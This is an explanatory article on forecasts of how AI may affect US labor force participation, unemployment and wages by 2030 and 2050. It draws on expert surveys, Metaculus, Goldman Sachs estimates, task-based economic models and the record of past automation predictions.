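# Will AI reduce US labor force participation or employment by 2030 or 2050?

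## What economists, AI experts and other forecasters expect for US employment

Economists, AI researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters disagree about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on employment in the United States. AI systems already do or speed up part of the work in programming, customer support and clerical jobs. Economists call the loss of particular jobs to a technology "displacement." It is harder to determine the net employment effect, which is how much AI will change the number of Americans working in 2030 or 2050 after some displaced workers have found other jobs and others have not.

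The labor force participation rate is the share of the civilian population aged 16 and over that is working or looking for work. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job and looking for one. The employment-population ratio is the share of the same civilian population that has a job, which equals the participation rate times (1 − the unemployment rate). At the start of 2025, participation was 62.6% and unemployment was about 4%, so the ratio was about 60%.

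A customer service agent who loses her job to a chatbot and looks for another one raises the unemployment rate. If she gives up looking, she no longer counts as unemployed and lowers the participation rate instead. The employment-population ratio falls in both cases, but a forecast of unemployment alone can miss the people who stop looking for work.

Participation would also fall gradually without AI because the population is aging. In a hypothetical example, 80% of adults under 65 participate, as do 20% of those 65 and over. If the older group grows from 20% to 25% of all adults, overall participation falls from 68% to 65%, even though the rate within each age group is unchanged. Analysts therefore often look separately at prime-age people (25 to 54), whose participation depends little on schooling and retirement.

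### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The most detailed numbers come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute and coauthors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Everyone gave an unconditional forecast, meaning a best estimate without any required assumption about AI, and then separate estimates for three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

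In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, and robotaxis drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance programming, paralegal and customer service work, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe only what AI can do at human cost and reliability, so respondents had to judge how fast firms would adopt it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher probability, 16.1%.

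The sample has weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished a survey that took about eight hours, and 121 remained after the researchers checked their credentials. Only two of the 69 economists came from the "well-known" category, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were younger, more often European and less cited than those on the invitation lists. Weighting by experience and region corrects some of this, but it cannot correct for other differences between people who are willing to complete such a long survey and those who are not.

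The response rate was even lower among AI company staff. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part, cites about 2,209 industry names on the invitation lists and 30 completed surveys, a completion rate of one or two percent. It suggests that the employees who saw the least impact may have been the ones with time to respond. That is a guess, and with so few responses, the most worried employees could just as easily have been the keenest to answer.

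The survey's interface also displayed charts of past values prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have anchored on them too heavily.

The median forecasts, in percent, are these:

| Group and measure | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, participation | 61.0 | 59.1 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| AI experts, participation | 61.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
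| Superforecasters, participation | 62.0 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| Public, participation | 62.0 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| Economists, unemployment | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| AI experts, unemployment | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Superforecasters, unemployment | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Public, unemployment | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

Some medians differ slightly within the paper because they are based on different numbers of respondents. The economists' median for 2030 in the rapid scenario is 59.1% in the figure and 59.3% in the text. The AI experts' median unemployment forecast for 2050 in the same scenario is 8.0% in the text, rather than 7.6%.

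Most of the expected change is in participation. Multiplying the medians of the economists' unconditional forecasts gives a rough estimate of the employment-population ratio, which would fall from 60% at the start of 2025 to about 58% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. In the rapid scenario, the 2050 figure is about 52%. Even the unconditional forecast for 2050 would put the participation rate below 60%, where the annual rate was last in the 1960s, before women entered paid work in large numbers.

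The AI experts' forecasts are close to the economists', and their unconditional forecast for participation in 2050 is higher. Both groups' forecasts differ widely from those of some prominent company leaders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. When the surveyed AI experts were asked for a level that they thought unemployment had only a 10% chance of exceeding in 2030, their median answer was 8.3%.

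The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. For participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario, a typical economist's range runs from 45.5% (the median 10th percentile) to 61% (the median 90th percentile). The paper also pools every economist's full distribution, which gives a wider range of about 45% to 65% because it includes disagreement among economists as well as each one's own uncertainty. Roughly a seventh of the pooled probability is below 45%. Participation that low would mean tens of millions of people out of the labor force.

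### The "10 million lost jobs"

The study's most widely repeated number is a loss of 10 million jobs. Karger and colleagues derive it by comparing two scenarios for 2050. Economists expect labor force participation of 59.2% if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. In a population of about 270 million, that 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million. Participation was 62% in February 2026, so the difference accounts for 60% of the 7-point fall in the rapid scenario. The researchers describe this share as "roughly half" in their abstract.

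The calculation counts people in the labor force, including the unemployed, rather than jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, nevertheless gives the figure as "10 million jobs". Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reproduces a thread from the institute in which "roughly 10 million fewer jobs" appears next to the 55% rate, as if it measured the entire decline, which would be about 19 million people. Counting jobs also requires the unemployment rate, which economists put at 5% in the slow scenario and 6% in the rapid one. The employment-population ratio then differs by about 4.5 points between the two scenarios, or some 12 million jobs at today's population.

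Both figures assume a scenario that economists give a 14% chance. Their unconditional forecasts differ much less from their forecasts for the slow scenario. The unconditional median is 0.5 points lower in 2030 (61.0% against 61.5%), or about 1.4 million people, and 0.9 points lower in 2050 (58.3% against 59.2%), or about 2.4 million. These small differences are the closest the survey comes to an overall estimate of AI's effect on participation.

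The estimate may also be too small. The subtraction treats the slow scenario as a world without AI effects, but in that scenario AI already does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The estimate therefore leaves out any displacement that economists expect there. Karger and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. They add that worlds with fast and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways, so the gap between them isn't a clean measure of cause and effect. They also note that population growth would make the count of people larger.

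The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic projections for Congress, expects participation to average 62.4% in 2025–29 and 62.1% in 2046–50, according to figures that Karger and colleagues cite. The median economist's forecast for 2050 is 3.8 points lower. Even in the slow scenario it is 2.9 points lower, so about three quarters of the gap has little to do with fast AI progress. Karger and colleagues describe the expected declines as consistent with demographic shifts, but the Budget Office also has to allow for aging and projects almost no decline.

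Several things could explain this. Economists may have extended the downward trend of the past two decades, which appeared in the charts they were given. They may expect less immigration than the Budget Office does, or more displacement from merely useful AI. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The 58.3% is not a forecast of AI's effect, because it includes a decline that economists mostly expect anyway.

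### What the forecasters disagree about

Economists can disagree about employment in 2050 because they expect different progress in AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects on the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who has compared forecasts of AI and growth, argued in 2025 that the first kind of disagreement dominates: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues, who quote this passage, tested the claim and concluded that the disagreement is mainly about the economics.

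Their method splits up the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of spread. Imagine drawing a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities (rapid, or slow and moderate lumped together), then drawing an economist, then drawing a participation rate from that economist's own distribution. The total variance of the result obeys an identity:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | scenario)] + Var(E[Y | scenario])

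Here Y is the participation rate and E stands for an average. The first term is the spread that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the spread of the average outcome from one scenario to the other. Each term then splits again, into doubt within a single forecaster's mind and differences between forecasters. For the economists' participation forecasts the shares are:

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
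|---|---|---|
| A forecaster's own doubt about the outcome, given the scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Differences between forecasters about the outcome, given the scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| A forecaster's own doubt about which scenario will come | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Differences between forecasters about which scenario will come | 0.2% | 0.2% |

For 2050, disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 39.7% of the total variance, and disagreement about AI's pace accounts for 0.2%. Among AI experts, the shares are 61.7% and 0.7%.

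In the raw answers, the middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top lowers expected participation in 2050 by only about 0.4 points, because the forecast for the rapid scenario is only about three points below a blend of the other two scenarios. Economists' forecasts of participation in the rapid scenario vary much more, with the middle half running from 50% to 60%.

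A rougher calculation, which treats the economists' medians as averages, supports the same conclusion for 2030. The medians are 61.5% in the slow scenario, 60.7% in the moderate and 59.1% in the rapid. Weighted by the economists' own probabilities for the scenarios, they average 60.8%. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 60%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, lowers the average by about one percentage point, to 59.9%. On these numbers, an economist who became convinced that very capable AI was imminent would hardly need to change their employment forecast. To change it much, they would need a different view of what happens after such AI arrives.

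Cunningham's position still has some merit. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest, economist Daron Acemoglu's, assumes that AI affects 4.6% of all tasks within ten years, while the highest comes from a model in which AI automates most tasks within two decades. This range suggests that forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do, but the 4.6% also depends on an economic assumption. Acemoglu multiplied the 20% of tasks that AI could affect by the 23% of those that firms could profitably automate. The two views also reflect different groups of forecasters, since Cunningham's list includes projections of near-total automation and few survey respondents expected anything similar.

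Karger and colleagues caution that each scenario combines cognitive abilities with robotics, so two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may picture different combinations of the two. One may also picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid and the other AI far beyond that. The method would count either difference as disagreement about economics, when it is really disagreement about AI. The researchers think the effect is limited, because respondents who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same way, imagining faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics.

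Bayesian Investor raises a more serious problem for the 2050 figures, which is that the scenarios stop at 2030. This forecaster expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s under both moderate and rapid progress, so the choice of scenario made little difference to the 2050 forecast. Another forecaster might assume that progress stalls in 2031. The two would disagree about AI progress after 2030, but the decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economics. The 39.7% economic share for 2050 is therefore probably too high. This problem affects the 2030 figures much less, and there the economic share is still far larger than the share for AI's pace, at 11.6% against 0.2%.

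### Later and rival forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI specialists, economists and others run by the same institute, provides a partial check on the main study. In February 2026 it put a shortened version of the questionnaire to 231 experts, who expected faster AI progress than the main study's respondents did. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, against 10% in the main study, and the median AI expert gave it 23%, against 15%. Even so, the panel's economists forecast slightly higher participation than those in the main study, at 61.4% in 2030 and 60.0% in 2050, and the same 55.0% for 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues caution that the two samples differ in composition as well as timing. Computer scientists, whom the main study did not survey as a group, forecast the lowest participation in the rapid scenario, with a median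 of 50% for 2050 and the middle half of forecasts between 30% and 57%.

Economists have remained uncertain since the surveys closed. In July 2026, hundreds of them acknowledged that AI's effects are hard to foresee, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'We are driving in the fog'*.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus are more pessimistic. Anyone can register and forecast there, and five paid forecasters with strong records also take part and explain their reasoning. The current median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that total US employment will be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. These are changes in the number of people employed, so they are not directly comparable with participation rates. If that number stays flat while the population grows, the share of people employed falls.

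The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow about 3% over a decade. The Metaculus crowd's central forecast puts employment in 2035 about 7% lower than that growth would imply, a gap of roughly four percentage points in the employment-population ratio. The economists in the institute's survey expect a gap of about that size between slow and rapid AI progress, but only by 2050.

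The share of the shortfall caused by AI is less certain. Metaculus attributes most of it to AI, based on that government baseline and on its forecasters' written reasoning, in which they describe AI as the main driver. This evidence does not rule out a recession or some other shock. Metaculus has also asked forecasters to predict employment if AI stays at roughly its 2026 level, and it plans to publish the comparison.

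## Why most labor economists expect small effects on total employment

Economists who expect AI to have little effect on total employment may still expect major disruption in the labor market. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, labor market economist Guy Berger (2026) sets out a version of the view he considers mainstream. He is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. He also expects a great deal of "gross" disruption, with occasionally rapid changes in which occupations and industries employ people, and falling wages for some of the workers affected. He expects most of these changes to offset one another in the total.

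Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave similar reasons for their participation forecasts. Economists put most weight on two opposing forces: AI takes over work that people do now, and workers move to other occupations, some of them new. Many forecasters expected the losses to come first and new jobs to make up for them later, at least if AI progress is slow or moderate.

### Tasks, prices and jobs

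An occupation consists of many tasks, and AI can rarely do all of them. Erik Brynjolfsson and coauthors asked online workers to rate how well the activities in 974 occupations suited machine learning. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) reports that most of these occupations had some suitable tasks and few, if any, had only suitable ones. It concludes that employers will redesign many jobs rather than eliminate them.

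The tasks that AI can't do limit how much labor a firm can save. If AI takes over 30% of the hours in a job, the firm saves at most 30% of the labor, however fast the AI is, and less if someone has to check the results. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that checking and supervision are becoming a larger part of work, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. The remaining human tasks can also become more valuable. The labor economist David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that computers raise the value of human problem-solving, adaptability and creativity by replacing people in routine tasks.

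Even a large saving in labor doesn't settle what happens to employment, because cheaper output can sell in larger quantities. Suppose AI takes over 30% of the work in an occupation at negligible cost, so that 70 people can produce what 100 did before. Suppose also that wages are the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price falls by 30%. The outcome then depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity, sales grow by a factor of 0.7^(−ε), and employment changes by a factor of

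0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1−ε)

The table's middle column gives the number of workers, starting from 100, under these assumptions. In the last column, wages make up only half of the price, so the same labor saving lowers the price by 15%.

| Elasticity of demand | Workers, if wages are the whole price | Workers, if wages are half the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales don't respond) | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 76 |
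| 1 | 100 | 82 |
| 2 | 143 | 97 |

The same AI can lower employment, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how demand responds. The last column is less encouraging, since employment holds only if the elasticity is about 2.2. Employment also becomes more sensitive to demand as AI does more of the work. Dario Amodei has recently suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, but to keep the same number of people employed, they would have to produce and sell ten times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, only 32 of every 100 workers would remain.

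However, total employment doesn't have to fall when an occupation shrinks. Customers who pay less for one service have money left for others, and owners who keep the savings as profit can spend or invest them. Berger thinks analyses of AI pay too little attention to this spending and investment. He argues that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment need to explain what all the additional output is for.

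### New work, slow adoption and changes of job

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019) provides the standard framework for these arguments. It treats production as a range of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation displaces workers from some tasks, but it also raises productivity, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks in which people have an advantage create more work for them. The net effect depends on the relative size of these forces and may not favor workers.

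From 1940 to about 1980, new work appeared largely in factories and the clerical jobs around them, according to a SciTechDaily account of a study of US occupations. Since then, it has appeared mostly in specialized professions and lower-paid services. Autor has become less confident about this mechanism. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cite his 2022 argument that digital technologies may no longer create new tasks as quickly as before.

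Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, or roughly 0.7% over a decade. His estimate is the lowest on Tom Cunningham's list, and it implies that the labor market will have little to adjust to. Spread over the 4.6% of tasks affected, the gain is an average cost saving of about 15% per task. If firms could profitably automate all of the 20% of tasks that he considers open to AI, rather than under a quarter of them, the same saving would add only about 3% over the decade. Economists who expect AI to do far more tasks, or to do them far more cheaply, can reject this estimate. Small productivity gains aren't wholly reassuring for workers, because they create little of the extra demand that would offset displacement.

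Several economists in the survey expected little change by 2030, mainly because they thought AI would spread slowly. One wrote that regulation and the time needed to build AI into production would keep the effect low unless AI progress was rapid. The median economist expected generative AI to assist only about 10% of work hours in 2030, rising to 40% in 2050. Managers may also keep staff for reasons unrelated to output. The political writer Richard Hanania, quoted by Lichtenberg, suggests that one reason is to have somebody to share the blame.

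But slow diffusion only postpones the effect. The economist who cited regulation expected participation to "drop considerably" by 2050, with few people working in the traditional sense if progress is rapid. One Metaculus forecaster points out that competition could shorten the delay, because firms that use AI heavily put pressure on those that don't.

The last argument is that displaced workers find other jobs. One economist in the survey expected their job searches to help keep participation in 2030 close to its current level, and noted that one hour of paid work a week counts as participating. People could therefore work much less without lowering the participation rate. But changing occupations is harder when similar occupations are shrinking too. Song, Brand and colleagues, who study whether workers can escape disruption by switching occupations, write that AI is spreading faster than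 earlier shifts and affects professional, clerical and service work as well as factories. Economists in the survey also gave more weight than other groups did to people leaving the labor force because their skills have become obsolete.

### What the headline counts measure

Published estimates of the number of jobs "at risk" may refer to displacement, the net employment effect, or exposure, which is a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. An accountant who uses AI every day has an exposed job, but she may never lose it, and if she does, she may be working elsewhere three months later.

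The International Monetary Fund estimates that 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, lists this estimate among "alarmist projections", along with an earlier Goldman Sachs figure of 300 million jobs. Researchers usually rate exposure by asking experts, or an AI model, whether AI could reduce the time each task takes. In a list of exposure measures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics separates these theoretical ratings from newer ones based on records of how people use AI. Neither kind includes a forecast of how many workers employers will dismiss.

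The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) gives a projection of 92 million existing jobs displaced and 170 million new ones created worldwide by 2030, a net gain of 78 million. These figures include the effects of trade conflict, the green transition and other trends as well as technology, so they aren't an estimate of AI's effect. When the Forum asked more than 10,000 executives about AI alone, about 54% expected it to displace many existing jobs and 24% expected it to create many new ones.

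The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research group, instead estimates how many US workers may have to change occupation by 2035, and puts the number at 6 million to 16 million.

### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed economies. From this he calculates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

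Briggs's estimate of displacement has risen. In August 2025, he and his colleague Sarah Dong put it at 6–7%, with a range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026, his estimate was about 9%, or 15 million workers over a decade. The productivity assumption was 15% in both 2025 and October 2026, so the increase must come from another part of the calculation. Briggs described these workers in June as people who would be "reallocated to new positions" and in October as displaced.

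Even 15 million displaced workers may barely affect total employment if they lose their jobs gradually and find new ones. Spread evenly over ten years, the displacements come to 125,000 a month, while US employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026. If each displaced worker took six months to find another job, about 750,000 of them would be out of work at any time, less than half a percent of the labor force. But if none of them ever found another job, 15 million fewer of them would be employed after ten years.

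Briggs expects the losses to be spread unevenly over time. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady in past expansions, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose. Four recessions with very different causes are a small sample. But if the pattern held and half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a two-year slump, more than 300,000 people would lose their jobs each month, while other employers were also hiring less.

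In their November 2026 outlook, Goldman's economists forecast no recession for 2027. Lichtenberg reports that they expect one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before AI displacement begins to have a larger effect. The forecast is hard to test for now, because we would also see few layoffs in a growing economy if AI displaced hardly anyone.

### The record of past predictions

Economists often answer warnings about AI by pointing to earlier warnings that didn't come true. In the best-known one, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* describes their method. Machine learning researchers first labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, judging whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks if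 it had enough data. Frey and Osborne then used these labels in a statistical model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and counted the jobs in those above 70%.

The 47% was thus an estimate of what machines could technically do, perhaps within "a decade or two". It did not measure how many firms would buy them or how many new jobs would appear. The BCG Henderson Institute notes that the United States had 17 million more jobs a decade later. That refutes the popular reading of the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but not the estimate itself, whose two decades end in 2033.

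Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, while low-risk occupations did better than either. It fell by 51% among telemarketers and 47% among switchboard operators, but grew by 131% among fashion and other models, who were rated among the easiest workers to replace. Because the averages count every occupation equally, models had a large effect, and without them the high-risk average would also be about −6%. The scores therefore contained some information about which occupations would lose jobs, but the sample is too small and the pandemic too disruptive to say how much.

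A Bureau of Labor Statistics article examined occupations that writers on automation considered threatened, and found little sign of a general acceleration in job loss since 1999. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) measured changes in the mix of occupations and found that 1990–2017 was less disruptive than any earlier period back to 1880. The US economy has therefore absorbed faster occupational change than most current workers have seen.

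Official forecasters have nevertheless tended to expect too little change. According to *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025), the Bureau's occupational projections usually get the direction right but have understated the total shift between occupations by a factor of two to three. For instance, the number of data scientists grew by 553% when the Bureau had projected 23%. Such errors concern the mix of jobs and can cancel out in total employment, but they are a reason not to treat an official projection of little change as evidence that disruption will be mild.

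### Why AI could break the pattern

Critics reply that past machines replaced narrow skills. An automatic switchboard could connect calls but couldn't answer letters, so a displaced operator could move to another clerical job. In 2015 Autor still described the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense as "immense". Frey and Osborne had likewise assumed that perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence would be hard to automate. Broady and colleagues review how far robotics and generative AI have since advanced in all three areas. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as people can, new work no longer guarantees new jobs for people.

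Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics around 2054, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important ones. The most aggressive forecasts, however, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities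 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

None of these misses was about employment, and Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs by now. Economists can therefore be wrong about AI's capabilities and still be right about jobs as long as adoption is slow. But adoption has also been somewhat faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. On a similar measure, the median economist in the institute's survey expected only about 10% by 2030.

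## Why AI company leaders and some economists expect large job losses

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest, and that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his emphasis has shifted several times since then. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with no job or very low pay. In May 2026 he was more hopeful and suggested that people would expand into whatever part of a job AI left to them. By June he was arguing that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

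Other company leaders have talked about incomes more than unemployment rates. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that governments might guarantee people an income but has since backed away from the idea, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income*. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted in December 2025 that work would become optional in less than 20 years. People in these positions see new AI systems before the public does, but they also sell them, and investors value an AI that replaces employees more than one that helps employees.

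Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, gave a much calmer account in July 2026, writing that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far. He found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He attributed this to AI's abilities remaining uneven. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and people who know their field get better results from it. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within the following year.

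Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, and it is evidence against the idea that AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. But McCrory's forecast runs to mid-2027 and Amodei's to 2030, so they could both be right. Comparing unemployment rates also misses people who have stopped looking for work, and can miss graduates who never got a first job in an exposed occupation.

### Why displaced workers might have nowhere to go

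Amodei argues that job losses could be large because a general substitute for human labor would also do the kinds of jobs that displaced workers moved into in the past. A bookkeeper whose employer automates invoicing might retrain as a financial analyst, but an AI that can do bookkeeping may learn financial analysis before she does. Firms could then meet extra demand by buying computing power instead of hiring.

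Amodei's argument can be tested by comparing how fast new tasks for people appear with how fast existing tasks are automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the two rates were roughly equal from 1947 to 1987, but that from 1987 to 2017 new tasks appeared only about half as fast as existing ones were automated. Amodei's argument implies that the ratio of new tasks to automated ones will fall toward zero, at least for cognitive work.

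This argument applies less to plumbing, nursing or construction. Until robots improve, people who lose office jobs could in principle move into these jobs, so the size of the losses depends partly on how many do so and how long it takes.

### A model of unemployment up to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, is the most detailed attempt to work this out. McCrory is one of its five authors. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, its model divides production into tasks and assigns each to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. If a person reviews a contract for $100 and an AI system does it equally well for $60, the AI gets the contract. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of workers.

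The share of the economy's tasks that people lose is approximately

m × d × ψ × (1 − ρ)

Here m is the share of all tasks that AI can affect, d is the share of that work people or firms actually do with AI, ψ is the share of this that AI does without a worker, and ρ is the number of new human tasks for each one automated. In the modest scenario, the 2030 values give 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1% of tasks. In the extreme scenario, they give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 1, or 27%. Each of the four multiplied numbers differs between the scenarios by at most a factor of three, but the result differs by a factor of 27. People who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore have very different job forecasts.

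All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026 (m = 0.14 and d = 0.10). By the start of 2030, that share would have to triple to reach the modest scenario and grow about 21-fold, to 30%, to reach the extreme one.

Employers then want fewer cognitive workers. Firms would keep everyone if cognitive wages immediately fell far enough, but in the model wages close only half of the gap each year, so firms lay people off. Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups of occupations, but their search is less effective outside their own group, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find work switch groups. Searching across groups is about half as effective as normal in the substantial scenario and about a quarter as effective in the extreme scenario.

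These are the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
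| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, unemployment in the model would be 3.8% and the labor share (the part of national income paid to workers) would be 60%.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. For every eight jobs that cognitive occupations lose, roughly five more people are out of work and three more have jobs elsewhere. Even so, the overall unemployment rate is 11.9%, only just inside Amodei's range of 10–20%. Reaching the upper half of that range by 2030 would take more automation than in this scenario, or another problem such as a deep recession.

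New tasks could make a large difference even if they only partly offset automation. Under the paper's formulas, the extreme scenario eventually reduces the number of cognitive workers that employers want by about 23%. If new tasks instead appeared at half the rate of automation, as in recent decades, and everything else stayed the same, the reduction would be about 10%.

Wages matter as much as employment. When Korinek and colleagues let cognitive wages adjust immediately in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers was only 2.6%, but their wages were 42% lower than without AI. With the same technology but very slow wage adjustment, their unemployment rate reached 24%. An economist could therefore correctly predict low unemployment and still miss a large fall in these workers' pay.

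The size of the labor force also follows a fixed path in the model. Somebody who could earn only 58% of her expected salary keeps working or looking for work, though in reality she might retire early or stay home with her children. The model can therefore produce unemployment but not a fall in participation, even though the economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected most of the change to be in participation.

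If participation stays at 62%, the extreme scenario lowers the employment-population ratio from about 60% to 55% by 2030. As a rough comparison, the surveyed economists' median forecasts for the rapid scenario imply about 56%. But AI is much more capable in the rapid scenario, where it can outdo people at most cognitive and physical work, than in the extreme scenario, where it performs less than a third of all tasks. To forecast similar employment despite this difference, the economists must expect firms to adopt AI slowly or workers to adapt well.

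Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and don't offer them as predictions. They leave out robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. They also leave out the effect of laid-off workers spending less, which could eliminate other people's jobs. On the other hand, they assume that demand responds weakly when AI makes a task cheaper (an elasticity of 0.5), while published estimates range from below one to above one. A stronger response would preserve more cognitive jobs.

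The scenarios differ little through 2027, so low unemployment in 2026 is consistent with all of them, including the extreme one. McCrory's July finding therefore doesn't contradict the model he helped build.

### Wages and work in 2050

In the longer run, much depends on whether machines can do all necessary work. If they can't, the remaining work becomes a bottleneck as everything else gets cheaper, and the people who do it can earn more. This is why wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third in the extreme scenario.

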